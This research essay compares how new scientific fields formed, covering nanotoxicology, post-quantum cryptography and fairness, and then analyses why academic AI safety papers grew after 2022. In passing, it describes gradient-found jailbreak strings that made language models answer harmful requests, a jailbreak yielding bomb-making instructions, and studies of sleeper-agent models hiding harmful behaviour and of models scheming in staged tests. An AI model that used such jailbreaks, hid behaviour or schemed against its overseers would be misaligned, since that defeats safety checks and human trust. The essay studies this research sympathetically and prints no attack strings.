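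The number of papers also rose, but how long it kept rising depends on how nanotoxicology is defined. Gonçalves and colleagues found a peak of more than 380 nanotoxicology articles a year around 2014–2016, then a decline until 2023–2024 and a partial recovery in 2025. *Potential Environmental and Health Implications from the Scaled-Up Production and Disposal* searched much more broadly, for articles containing "toxicity" and any word beginning with "nano". It found 2,333 articles from 2012 and 8,071 from 2021, with no sign of a peak. Such a search probably picks up many medical papers that test a nanoparticle for delivering drugs and mention its toxicity. Karolinska Institutet's *Citation clusters in Nanotoxicology (2000-2022), colored by age* is also broad, mapping 51,263 publications grouped by their citations.

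Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers branching out into subjects with other names, such as nanosafety and "safety-by-design". If they are right, relabelling made uptake look smaller than it was. Counts of AI safety papers could also be too low if researchers keep studying a risk but stop using the field's name for it.

The narrow count peaked when American spending was highest, as we would expect if the money had drawn researchers in. But the papers came from around the world, nanotechnology was growing rapidly, and European chemicals law also created demand for toxicity data. A stronger test would compare how much American and European particle toxicologists changed their topics after 2005.

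Funding has since fallen. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) lists $53.9 million for "responsible development" in 2024, a category that also covers ethical and legal questions. It estimates $49.1 million for 2025 and proposes $15.5 million for 2026, which would be a 68% cut, compared with 32% for the initiative as a whole. If the cut happens, it would be possible to see how many researchers stay with a safety problem when its main funder withdraws.

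More papers did not always mean better knowledge of the risks. In *Nanotoxicology*, Ostrowski, Martin and colleagues (2009) reviewed the literature from 2000 to 2007 and found that it concentrated on basic materials, short-term toxic effects and laboratory tests on cells. Few studies covered consumer products or long-term exposure, and most articles did not specify how people would be exposed to the material.

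By 2014 there were more than 10,000 publications on nanosafety, half of them from the previous three years, according to Chemistry World's *Audit of safety studies reveals shortcomings*. The toxicologist Harald Krug reviewed this literature in *Nanosafety Research* (Krug, 2014) and found that many studies had serious errors, such as contamination or a poor description of the material tested. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the field still lacks standard test protocols and good data on chronic effects. Short tests on cells are probably the easiest projects for newcomers, so a rapid influx of researchers may have produced too many of these tests.

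### Post-quantum cryptography

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. The discovery drew people to work on quantum computers before it drew many to work on encryption that could resist them. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, judge that the discovery helped establish quantum computing as a field by 1996, because its security implications prompted the US government to fund research on the computers.

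A small group of cryptographers worked on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and held their own workshops from 2006. Other cryptographers were studying lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, for reasons unrelated to quantum computers. Several of the leading defences were later based on lattices, so many cryptographers could enter the field without learning much new mathematics.

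In 2015 the US National Security Agency announced plans to move to quantum-resistant encryption. The standards agency NIST opened a public competition for new methods in December 2016, with a deadline of 30 November 2017. Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and an analysis of its scheme's security. NIST published the entries and invited everyone to attack them. It offered no prize money, but cryptographers knew from NIST's earlier competitions that a winning design might come into use worldwide.

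| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted by the deadline | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted as complete | 69 |
| January 2019 | Chosen for the second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Finalists and alternates | 15 |
| July 2022 | Selected for standards | 4 |

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had worked on several of the entries, later found that researchers had broken 21 of the 69 accepted schemes during the first round and another 12 by 2023, or 48% in total. He counted a scheme as broken if its smallest proposed version was less secure than it should have been, so stronger versions of some of these schemes could still be secure.

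Two of the breaks took strikingly little computing power. In early 2022 Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could break a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core.

The competition therefore let academics contribute either by designing a scheme or by attacking someone else's and publishing a result that was hard to dispute. This produced research and checked its quality at the same time, which the nanotechnology grants did less well. The approach suits problems where a failure is easy to recognise. It is harder to apply to nanoparticles, because a toxicologist cannot quickly show that one is safe over 30 years.

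NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. On 3 December 2026, it said it remained confident in its standards after assessing new results on lattice cryptography from an Anthropic AI model.

The 82 submissions do not measure uptake, since some cryptographers joined several teams and many had already worked on the subject for years. Progress in building quantum computers and the National Security Agency's announcement also gave researchers reasons to enter at about the same time. Analysts could count the cryptographers who first published on quantum-resistant methods before and after 2016, and compare them with entrants to other areas of cryptography. NIST's second call, for more digital signature schemes, drew 40 complete submissions in 2023, after the agency had chosen its main winners, which is some further evidence that the format attracts entries.

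### New fields as social movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, explain how groups of researchers change what their field studies. In their theory, participants share a programme for intellectual change that conflicts with what their colleagues expect, and they organise to advance it. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said that new ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances, and that even the best ones do not succeed on their own.

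The theory makes four predictions about when such movements emerge and succeed.

| Prediction | Genetic toxicology | Nanomaterial safety | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-status researchers object to the field's direction | Yes, but for nearly 20 years with little effect | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Supporters can get money, jobs, equipment or prestige | Yes, after the mid-1960s | Yes, mainly money | Yes, mainly prestige |
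| Supporters have places to meet possible recruits | Oak Ridge, conferences and workshops | University centres | Workshops and a public online forum |
| Supporters present their ideas in terms the field already cares about | They compared chemicals with radiation | Officials linked safety to public acceptance of the technology | NIST used a familiar kind of competition |

Resources and meeting places mattered in all three histories. The theory fits genetic toxicology best, but Frickel had studied that field before publishing it, so the fit is not an independent test. Research on nanomaterials and quantum-resistant encryption hardly meets the definition of a movement, because few people in those fields objected to the work. Officials already considered these problems important and could offer money or recognition, so researchers had less need to campaign.

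The predictions are also difficult to disprove, because they describe success only as "more likely" under certain conditions, and a field that is succeeding usually attracts money and meeting places anyway. To test the predictions, an analyst would need to record those resources before a field grew, and include fields that had them and still failed. Muehlhauser describes the predictions as a starting point, and Frickel acknowledged in the interview that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions that produce movements. Frickel wanted studies that compare disciplines, countries and kinds of institution.

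### When a field can sustain itself

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment attempted a broader comparison of ten academic fields that aimed to build a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing. They counted a field as self-sustaining once it could attract money and people without relying on a small group of researchers or funders. For each year, they recorded which of 29 conditions were present, such as early prototypes or a prestigious advocate.

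Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The quickest took 5 years and the slowest, lab-grown meat, took 63. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field with fewer than 13 of the conditions is unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while one with more than 20 may be quite likely to. This favours improving several conditions at once over looking for a single decisive one.

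All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. But the two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more, so it was not enough by itself. Most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. The clearest differences were that all eight had early prototypes and no pushback from mainstream scientists, while the two failures had pushback and no prototypes.

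These findings come from quick historical research, usually 10 to 20 hours per field. The same person judged both the conditions and the year in which a field became self-sustaining. Someone unsure of the year might pick one when several conditions had just appeared, which would make the conditions look more predictive than they are.

Genetic toxicology supports the finding about advocates, since warnings from Muller and Lederberg did not establish the field. It also fits the finding about pushback, because many geneticists doubted the danger while the field stalled. However, the National Academy of Sciences committees gave their support only in 1970, after the society had formed, so acceptance may have resulted partly from the field's growth.

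The idea of a prototype is harder to apply to safety research, which aims to prevent harm and may not involve building anything. In genetic toxicology, the nearest equivalent is a working test for mutagens. Scientists had such tests about a decade before the field took off, so having a tool did not guarantee that researchers would take up the problem. In post-quantum cryptography, researchers had proposed usable schemes well before 2016, and the competition gave many of them a reason to finish and compare their designs.

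The definition also includes funding from many sources, which matters for safety research. Nanotoxicology had thousands of papers and its own journals, but a large share of its American funding came from a few agencies under one federal initiative. A field that looks established from its publication count can still be vulnerable to a change in one government's priorities.

### Fields that never formed

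We know about Lederberg's 1950 letter because genetic toxicology eventually became a field, with a society, archives and retired scientists for Frickel to interview. If it had stayed stalled, the letter would probably be a minor item in Lederberg's papers. Other scientists may have given equally good warnings and won grants without starting a field, and histories of successful fields leave them out.

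Snodin and Kinniment struggled to find fields that had made some progress and then failed. They chose atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build objects atom by atom, and a programme to repair the bodily damage that causes ageing. Snodin notes that they probably knew of both through communities interested in ambitious future technologies, where mainstream pushback may be unusually common. With only two failures, pushback could easily seem important just because of how they were chosen.

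The sociologist David Hess's concept of "undone science" offers another way to find missing fields. It refers to research that social movements or other civil-society groups consider valuable but that funders and scientists ignore or leave unfunded or incomplete. Because somebody asked for the research at the time, a historian can study its absence.

Hess, Frickel and others have described one such dispute over chlorinated chemicals. Environmental groups wanted regulators to treat thousands of these substances as a single class and phase them out, since testing each one would take far too long. Regulators and companies mostly continued to assess them individually. Academics were interested in chemical safety, but this approach to regulation gave toxicologists good reasons to study particular chemicals and much less reason to study the campaigners' concern, the class as a whole, or the alternatives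 to it.

Hess also studied nanomaterials as a case of undone science, because environmental organisations were calling for more safety research than the government was funding. The shortage of studies on chronic exposure suggests that important research on a subject can remain undone even as its literature grows.

Studies of undone science still leave out problems that no organised group noticed. Researchers could include more of these by starting from warnings instead of fields. For example, they could list every hazard that scientists raised at US congressional hearings over a decade, record the funding, advocates, tools and opposition each had at the time, and count the researchers who began working on it over the next 20 years. Some hazards would turn out to be false alarms, so experts would also need to judge how strong the evidence was at the time of each warning, without knowing what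 happened later.

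## Why did academic AI safety research grow so fast after 2022, and so unevenly?

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, language models became a central subject of machine-learning research, and they raised safety problems that academics could study with methods they already used. This is the best-supported explanation for the jump in safety papers, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. Almost every machine-learning researcher heard about ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

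*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that AI topics generally change abruptly, and did not attribute the growth in papers to any cause. A sudden jump is therefore not in itself evidence that a campaign or grant programme worked. Safety research was also growing before ChatGPT. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which used a wide definition of safety, found publications increasing from 2016 and suggested that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the subject as beginning to emerge within machine learning.

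The possible causes of the later jump predict growth in different places.

| Possible cause | Date | Where growth should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Capable chatbots | From November 2022 | Language models, among people already in machine learning |
| Downloadable models | From February 2023 | Work that examines or retrains a model |
| Public warnings | March to May 2023 | Catastrophic risks, such as deception and loss of control |
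| Grants | Spread over many years | Subjects and authors with funding |
| Company hiring | Spread over many years | Papers with company authors, and skills that companies want |
| Relabelling | Whenever "safety" became attractive | Subjects close to existing research |

### When researchers could have responded

Researchers choose what to work on months before a conference paper appears. The calls for papers for ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2023, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2024 show how long they had to respond to ChatGPT.

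| Conference | Papers due | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | Two months before |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | Five and a half months |
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | Ten months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 | Nearly eighteen months |

ICML's deadline usually falls around the end of January. Most authors in the 2023 count therefore had little or no time to respond to ChatGPT, while everyone in the 2024 count had at least ten months. That fits the steep rise in safety's share between those years. But the number of safety papers had already doubled between 2022 and 2023, so some of the growth probably began before ChatGPT.

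The timing fits other causes almost as well, because Meta's LLaMA model and the public warnings also arrived in the first five months of 2023. The statement on extinction came at the end of May, which was too late for NeurIPS 2023 but could have influenced papers for ICLR 2024. A change in the topics that conferences would consider is a less likely cause, because ICLR's list for 2023 already included safety and interpretability.

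Preprints show research activity more directly because researchers can post them as soon as they finish. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, assembled a database of events, grants and preprints and searched for terms associated with the field.

| Preprints posted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, counting each paper once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
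| Training on human preferences | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |

These are keyword counts, so the trends are more reliable than the totals. Many papers in the second row are about making chatbots more useful, with no particular concern for safety.

Safety preprints doubled in 2023, and work on training with human preferences grew more than sixfold. OpenAI had used that method to make ChatGPT, and LLaMA gave many academics a capable model to try it on. Interpretability work grew by only about 50% that year and grew fastest in 2025. A single event in 2022 or 2023 can't easily explain both patterns. The later rise in interpretability fits the spread of shared tools, although researchers may also have needed time to learn the subject.

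Monthly counts for 2023 would be more useful than yearly ones for testing whether the public warnings were the main trigger. A rise well under way by March would be evidence against this, while a sharp upturn in June would be evidence for it.

### Which causes fit the subjects and authors

The mix of topics in safety research changed as one would expect after chatbots arrived. In Silva's count, attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Much of this work tries to make language models follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which used a language model to group AI papers by meaning, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness.

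Part of the rise could have come from the growth of language-model research, without any change in researchers' interest in safety. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten language-model papers is about safety every year. If language models went from 15% of conference papers in 2023 to 42% in 2024, safety's share would go from 1.5% to 4.2%, matching the LessWrong count. Such a steep one-year rise in language-model papers seems unlikely. Counting safety papers as a share of language-model papers in each year would show how much of the growth this explains.

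Downloadable models also suit the subjects researchers chose. About 38% of the safety papers in Silva's data analyse a model's internals, and alignment training usually requires changing a model's parameters. But researchers could already do both with older models such as GPT-2. LLaMA let them study models closer to the ones people were using, so its effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

The public warnings are a weaker explanation for which subjects researchers took up. They concerned human extinction, yet control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. If the warnings had made researchers more worried about harm from AI in general, the share of papers on ethics might also have grown, but it stayed between 5% and 7%. The warnings may still have encouraged some researchers to relabel their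 work as safety, for example when their actual topic was jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its own rules).

Grants are a poor direct explanation for the growth, since most of the additional papers had no known funder. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 also ended a charitable fund that had given $18.7 million to AI safety that year, shortly before the number of papers began to rise rapidly. Grants also do a poor job of explaining why some subjects attracted more papers than others. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but roughly 37 times as many preprints on it as the average across subjects would predict for that sum. Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, had fewer preprints than its funding would predict.

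The 37-fold figure is probably too high, because it may leave out grants that covered interpretability along with other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave out $15.7 million through its deep learning call alone, some of it for interpretability. Even if all of that money had gone to interpretability, the subject would still have had more than twice as many preprints as expected.

Well-paid company jobs could have attracted students to safety research, but no published data link those jobs to students' choice of topic. Companies did not write most of the papers. When Strauss and colleagues divided credit for safety and reliability research by authorship, six universities received the equivalent of 438 papers and five companies received 255. Research on alignment and testing accelerated, possibly because academics followed the companies or because both responded to the same new models.

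### How much could be relabelling or wider definitions?

Analysts used one set of instructions for every year in each of the main counts, so the growth in those counts did not come from a broader definition of safety. This is less certain for ETO's count, because some of the rules ETO used to label articles for its classifier drew on publication year. If those rules made recent articles more likely to be labeled as safety research, part of the growth in ETO's count could be artificial.

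Relabelling among neighbouring subjects can't easily explain all the growth, though authors may still have changed how they described their work. Roytburg and Miller combine safety and ethics and include robustness and explainability, so a paper relabelled from one of these subjects to another would usually stay in their total. That total rose 58%, from 1,181 papers in 2023 to 1,871 in 2024. Accepted papers at Silva's ten conferences, most of which are also in Roytburg and Miller's data, rose 35%.

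Papers could also have entered the narrow count from general machine learning, because one new sentence about "alignment" might be enough. Silva's attempt to match the two datasets shows how unclear the boundary is. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety, Silva's classifier put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. A researcher whose work falls in the last two groups could probably enter the narrow count by changing the example in a paper's introduction, which is relabelling, or by testing a familiar method on a chatbot, which is a small but real change of topic.

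### How adversarial robustness became an academic subject

Two earlier subjects show what can make an AI concern easy for academics to take up. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make an image-recognition network name the wrong object. Security researchers had studied how to evade spam filters for years, but this finding concerned the networks that had just transformed computer vision.

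A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way to make such images:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error).

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or darker value would increase the model's error. The method moves every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. In the best-known example, a network labelled a picture a panda with 58% confidence, then labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

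Anyone with a trained network could reproduce the failure in a few lines of code. Researchers already shared standard collections of images, and they could measure success by a model's accuracy when changes to each image were limited to a chosen size. The main machine-learning conferences accepted the papers, so researchers did not need a new venue.

Each defence also gave other researchers something to attack. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Such attacks produced many papers and exposed weak results, somewhat like the later competition for quantum-resistant encryption. But limits on ε covered only part of the original concern, since a real attacker can put a sticker on a road sign instead of making invisible changes to a photograph.

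Language models gave these specialists a new target. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used gradients from downloadable models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The strings often worked on commercial chatbots too. Kolter had previously worked on defending image classifiers, so the new problem was close to his earlier work. The team also released a set of harmful requests that others could use to test new attacks and defences.

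### How algorithmic fairness became an academic subject

Fairness research had its own workshop by 2014, but a dispute over criminal justice made the field much more prominent. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and released the data. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

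The program's developer replied that people with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Researchers soon proved that both sides could be right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m),

where p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders that the program misses. Suppose v is 60% and m is 35% for two groups. If half of the first group reoffends, its false-alarm rate is 43%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, its rate is 29%. The rates differ even though a high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups.

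Computer scientists now had a striking case, a public dataset and several fairness measures that conflicted mathematically. In 2018 the field also gained its own conference, now called FAccT. It accepted 70 papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025, by Silva's count. Fairness remained part of wider machine learning research. Across AI ethics, the share of papers at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

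Having a convenient dataset had drawbacks here too. Critics objected that researchers used the COMPAS records as a standard test with little regard for how courts work. The workshop and some influential theory came before ProPublica's article, so the data helped an existing subject grow.

### Why some safety subjects spread and others stayed rare

Red-teaming had nearly everything that had helped these two subjects, while deception by AI systems and agent foundations had much less.

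| Subject | Demonstration | Shared material | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Altered images from 2013 | Standard image collections | Accuracy under attack |
| Algorithmic fairness | COMPAS in 2016 | Court records | Gaps in error rates |
| Red-teaming | Chatbots breaking their rules from late 2022 | Lists of harmful requests | Share of attacks that work |
| Interpretability | Mechanisms in image networks from 2020 | Downloadable models | No single accepted score |
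| Deception by AI systems | Laboratory cases, mostly from 2024 | Mostly scenarios written for one study | No single accepted score |
| Agent foundations | Mostly thought experiments | None | Proof, where the question is precise enough |

Interpretability is the awkward case for this explanation, because it became the largest safety subject without an agreed score. Academics could study it on downloadable models, and many would have wanted to know how neural networks work even if the networks had posed no danger. Interpretability was also already established among safety researchers. In Silva's data its broad category made up 56% of the 34 safety papers in 2020 and 33% of the 1,282 in 2025, so the number of papers grew about twentyfold even as its share fell. (The LessWrong analysis instead puts adversarial robustness first in 2020, probably because Silva treats the robustness of image classifiers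 as reliability.)

Red-teaming probably spread more easily than research on deception because the failures it finds are easy to see. Anyone who found a prompt that produced bomb-making instructions could show it to a reviewer. Researchers studying deception have to establish that the model has the relevant information and that its false answer isn't just a mistake. They may also have to build a setting in which deception would help the model achieve something.

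Several of the best-known demonstrations came too late for most papers at the 2024 conferences to build on them. Anthropic published its "sleeper agents" study, which trained models to hide harmful behaviour, in January 2024. In December that year, Apollo Research reported scheming by five of the six advanced models it tested in staged scenarios. If a lack of demonstrations was the main obstacle, the number of deception papers should have grown faster than the number of safety papers as a whole in 2025 and 2026. The published total of 34 deception papers covers all years combined, so it does not show whether this happened.

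The conference count also understates how much research on deception exists, because companies and non-profits often publish outside the main conferences. They produced both of those demonstrations.

Agent foundations had the least to attract academics. It went from 6 of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the other subjects grew. Downloadable models helped it little, because its questions often concern idealised agents that nobody has built. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, also shifted from technical research to communications and policy.

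Reasons for a subject's success are easy to find after it has succeeded, and six subjects are too few for a statistical test. In a fairer test, experts would rate many problems on the evidence available in 2021, without seeing the later paper counts. The explanation would gain support if the problems rated as having clear demonstrations and shared tests grew faster afterward than others of similar size.

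### What earlier forecasts got right

In 2020, when hardly any AI safety papers appeared at the main conferences, some people in the field were already arguing that academia contributed about as much to safety as the specialist community did. They also expected it to dwarf the specialists if trends continued. Their reasoning was that tens of thousands of academics worked on AI, so even a small proportion of useful work would add up:

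useful share = (capabilities share × overlap with safety + safety share) × transfer to advanced AI.

People who agreed about academia's size could still disagree about its contribution to AI safety. Suppose 90% of 100,000 academics work on capabilities, 3% of that work also improves safety, and another 2% of academics work on safety directly. If a tenth of all this safety work applies to advanced AI, it is equivalent to the work of 470 people, or (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.47% of the total. The original argument then assumed that such work was 80% less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, which would reduce the figure to 94. A sceptic who assumed a 98% reduction would get about 9. All these inputs are invented except the 80% reduction and the rough number of academics.

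The forecast about numbers has held up well. In 2026, papers without known backing outnumbered backed ones by more than five to one at ICLR and ICML. Some of the papers without known backing came from companies, and the specialists also publish elsewhere, so this does not prove that academics publish far more than the specialists overall. The argument about usefulness remains unsettled because there is no accepted way to measure how much a paper reduces the danger from advanced AI.

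*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 LessWrong post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, predicted that academic safety research would grow faster than safety research elsewhere. Its evidence was thin, mainly growing interest among five faculty members at one university. The paper counts fit the prediction but don't separate universities from companies well enough to confirm it.

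One commenter on the post expected academics to be more interested in adversarial robustness and interpretability than in alignment itself. Another reasoned that computer science venues want authors to show that something works or to explain a known phenomenon with theory. That commenter expected most new funding to go to making current systems follow their developers' intentions under attack, to responsible use, and to traditional hazard analysis, and probably none to aligning fully autonomous agents with everyone's interests.

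These predictions were largely right about the conferences. Interpretability, adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up more than half of the safety papers in the LessWrong analysis. Alignment training came second, but much of it deals with current chatbots, so its rank doesn't necessarily contradict the first commenter. Traditional hazard analysis did better in the National Science Foundation's first safety grants than at these conferences. There is less evidence of the expected blurring of safety and responsible use, since only 11% of safety abstracts in Silva's data mention harm to people or social groups.

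### Did academics take only the convenient problems?

Some safety specialists would find these results disappointing. One commenter on the 2023 post expected academic work to be tractable but not neglected or especially important, and to accidentally speed up AI capabilities. On this view, a thousand papers on jailbreaking might do little to control a system that can outwit its supervisors. The spread of training on human preferences gives the complaint some support, because the method made chatbots safer in some ways but also much easier to sell.

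How much this imbalance matters depends on whether one solution can replace another. Suppose a safe outcome requires solving two problems, with independent chances of success of 80% and 10%. The chance of solving both is then 8%. Raising the first chance to 90% increases the chance of solving both to 9%, while raising the second to 20% increases it to 16%. But if either solution would be enough, effort on the easier problem may be well spent even when the harder one is neglected.

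Defenders of tractable research reply that it trains people for harder problems. A student who learns to find hidden features in a small model could later look for signs of deception in a larger one, and the move from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots shows that such skills can transfer. However, both kinds of attack had clear tests, and moving from jailbreaking to agent foundations would be a much bigger change.

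The reply also depends on people staying in the field, and only 22% of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had more than one paper there. Analysts could follow people whose first safety paper was on a convenient subject and see how many wrote about deception, control or agent foundations within five years. They would need to compare these people with similar machine-learning researchers who had not published on safety, because these subjects may become more popular anyway. Most newcomers entered too recently for such a study to be conclusive.

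The same commenter thought that perhaps 0.05% of academic safety work could turn out to be critical, because academia is so large. That would be about one of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong analysis. If so, an increase in ordinary papers could still be worthwhile, provided somebody recognised the important one.

### Which explanations have the most support

The arrival of capable chatbots is the best-supported trigger, since it fits the dates, the shift towards language models and the large number of authors without known ties to the specialist community. Downloadable models are the next best supported, and probably mattered most for research on interpretability and training. Much of the difference in growth between subjects is explained by whether they had familiar methods and clear tests, but this doesn't explain why growth accelerated in 2023, because many of those methods were older.

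Relabelling almost certainly contributed to the growth, but its share could be large or small. The evidence that public warnings contributed is weaker, because so few papers addressed the dangers they described. Company hiring is a plausible cause but nearly untested. New grants have the least support as a direct cause of the jump, though earlier grants may have helped produce the research that later entrants built on.

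Present data can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, LLaMA, GPT-4 and the public warnings, which all arrived within about six months. They also can't show how much of the growth came from researchers following one another once safety papers had become common. The best available comparison might be between researchers who already studied language in 2021 and similar researchers whose subjects chatbots affected less, such as optimisation theory. Both groups heard the warnings, but the first could work on chatbots with much less retraining. If safety papers rose much faster in the first group, that would suggest that the new models and the ease of switching mattered more than the warnings, though it would not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of LLaMA.
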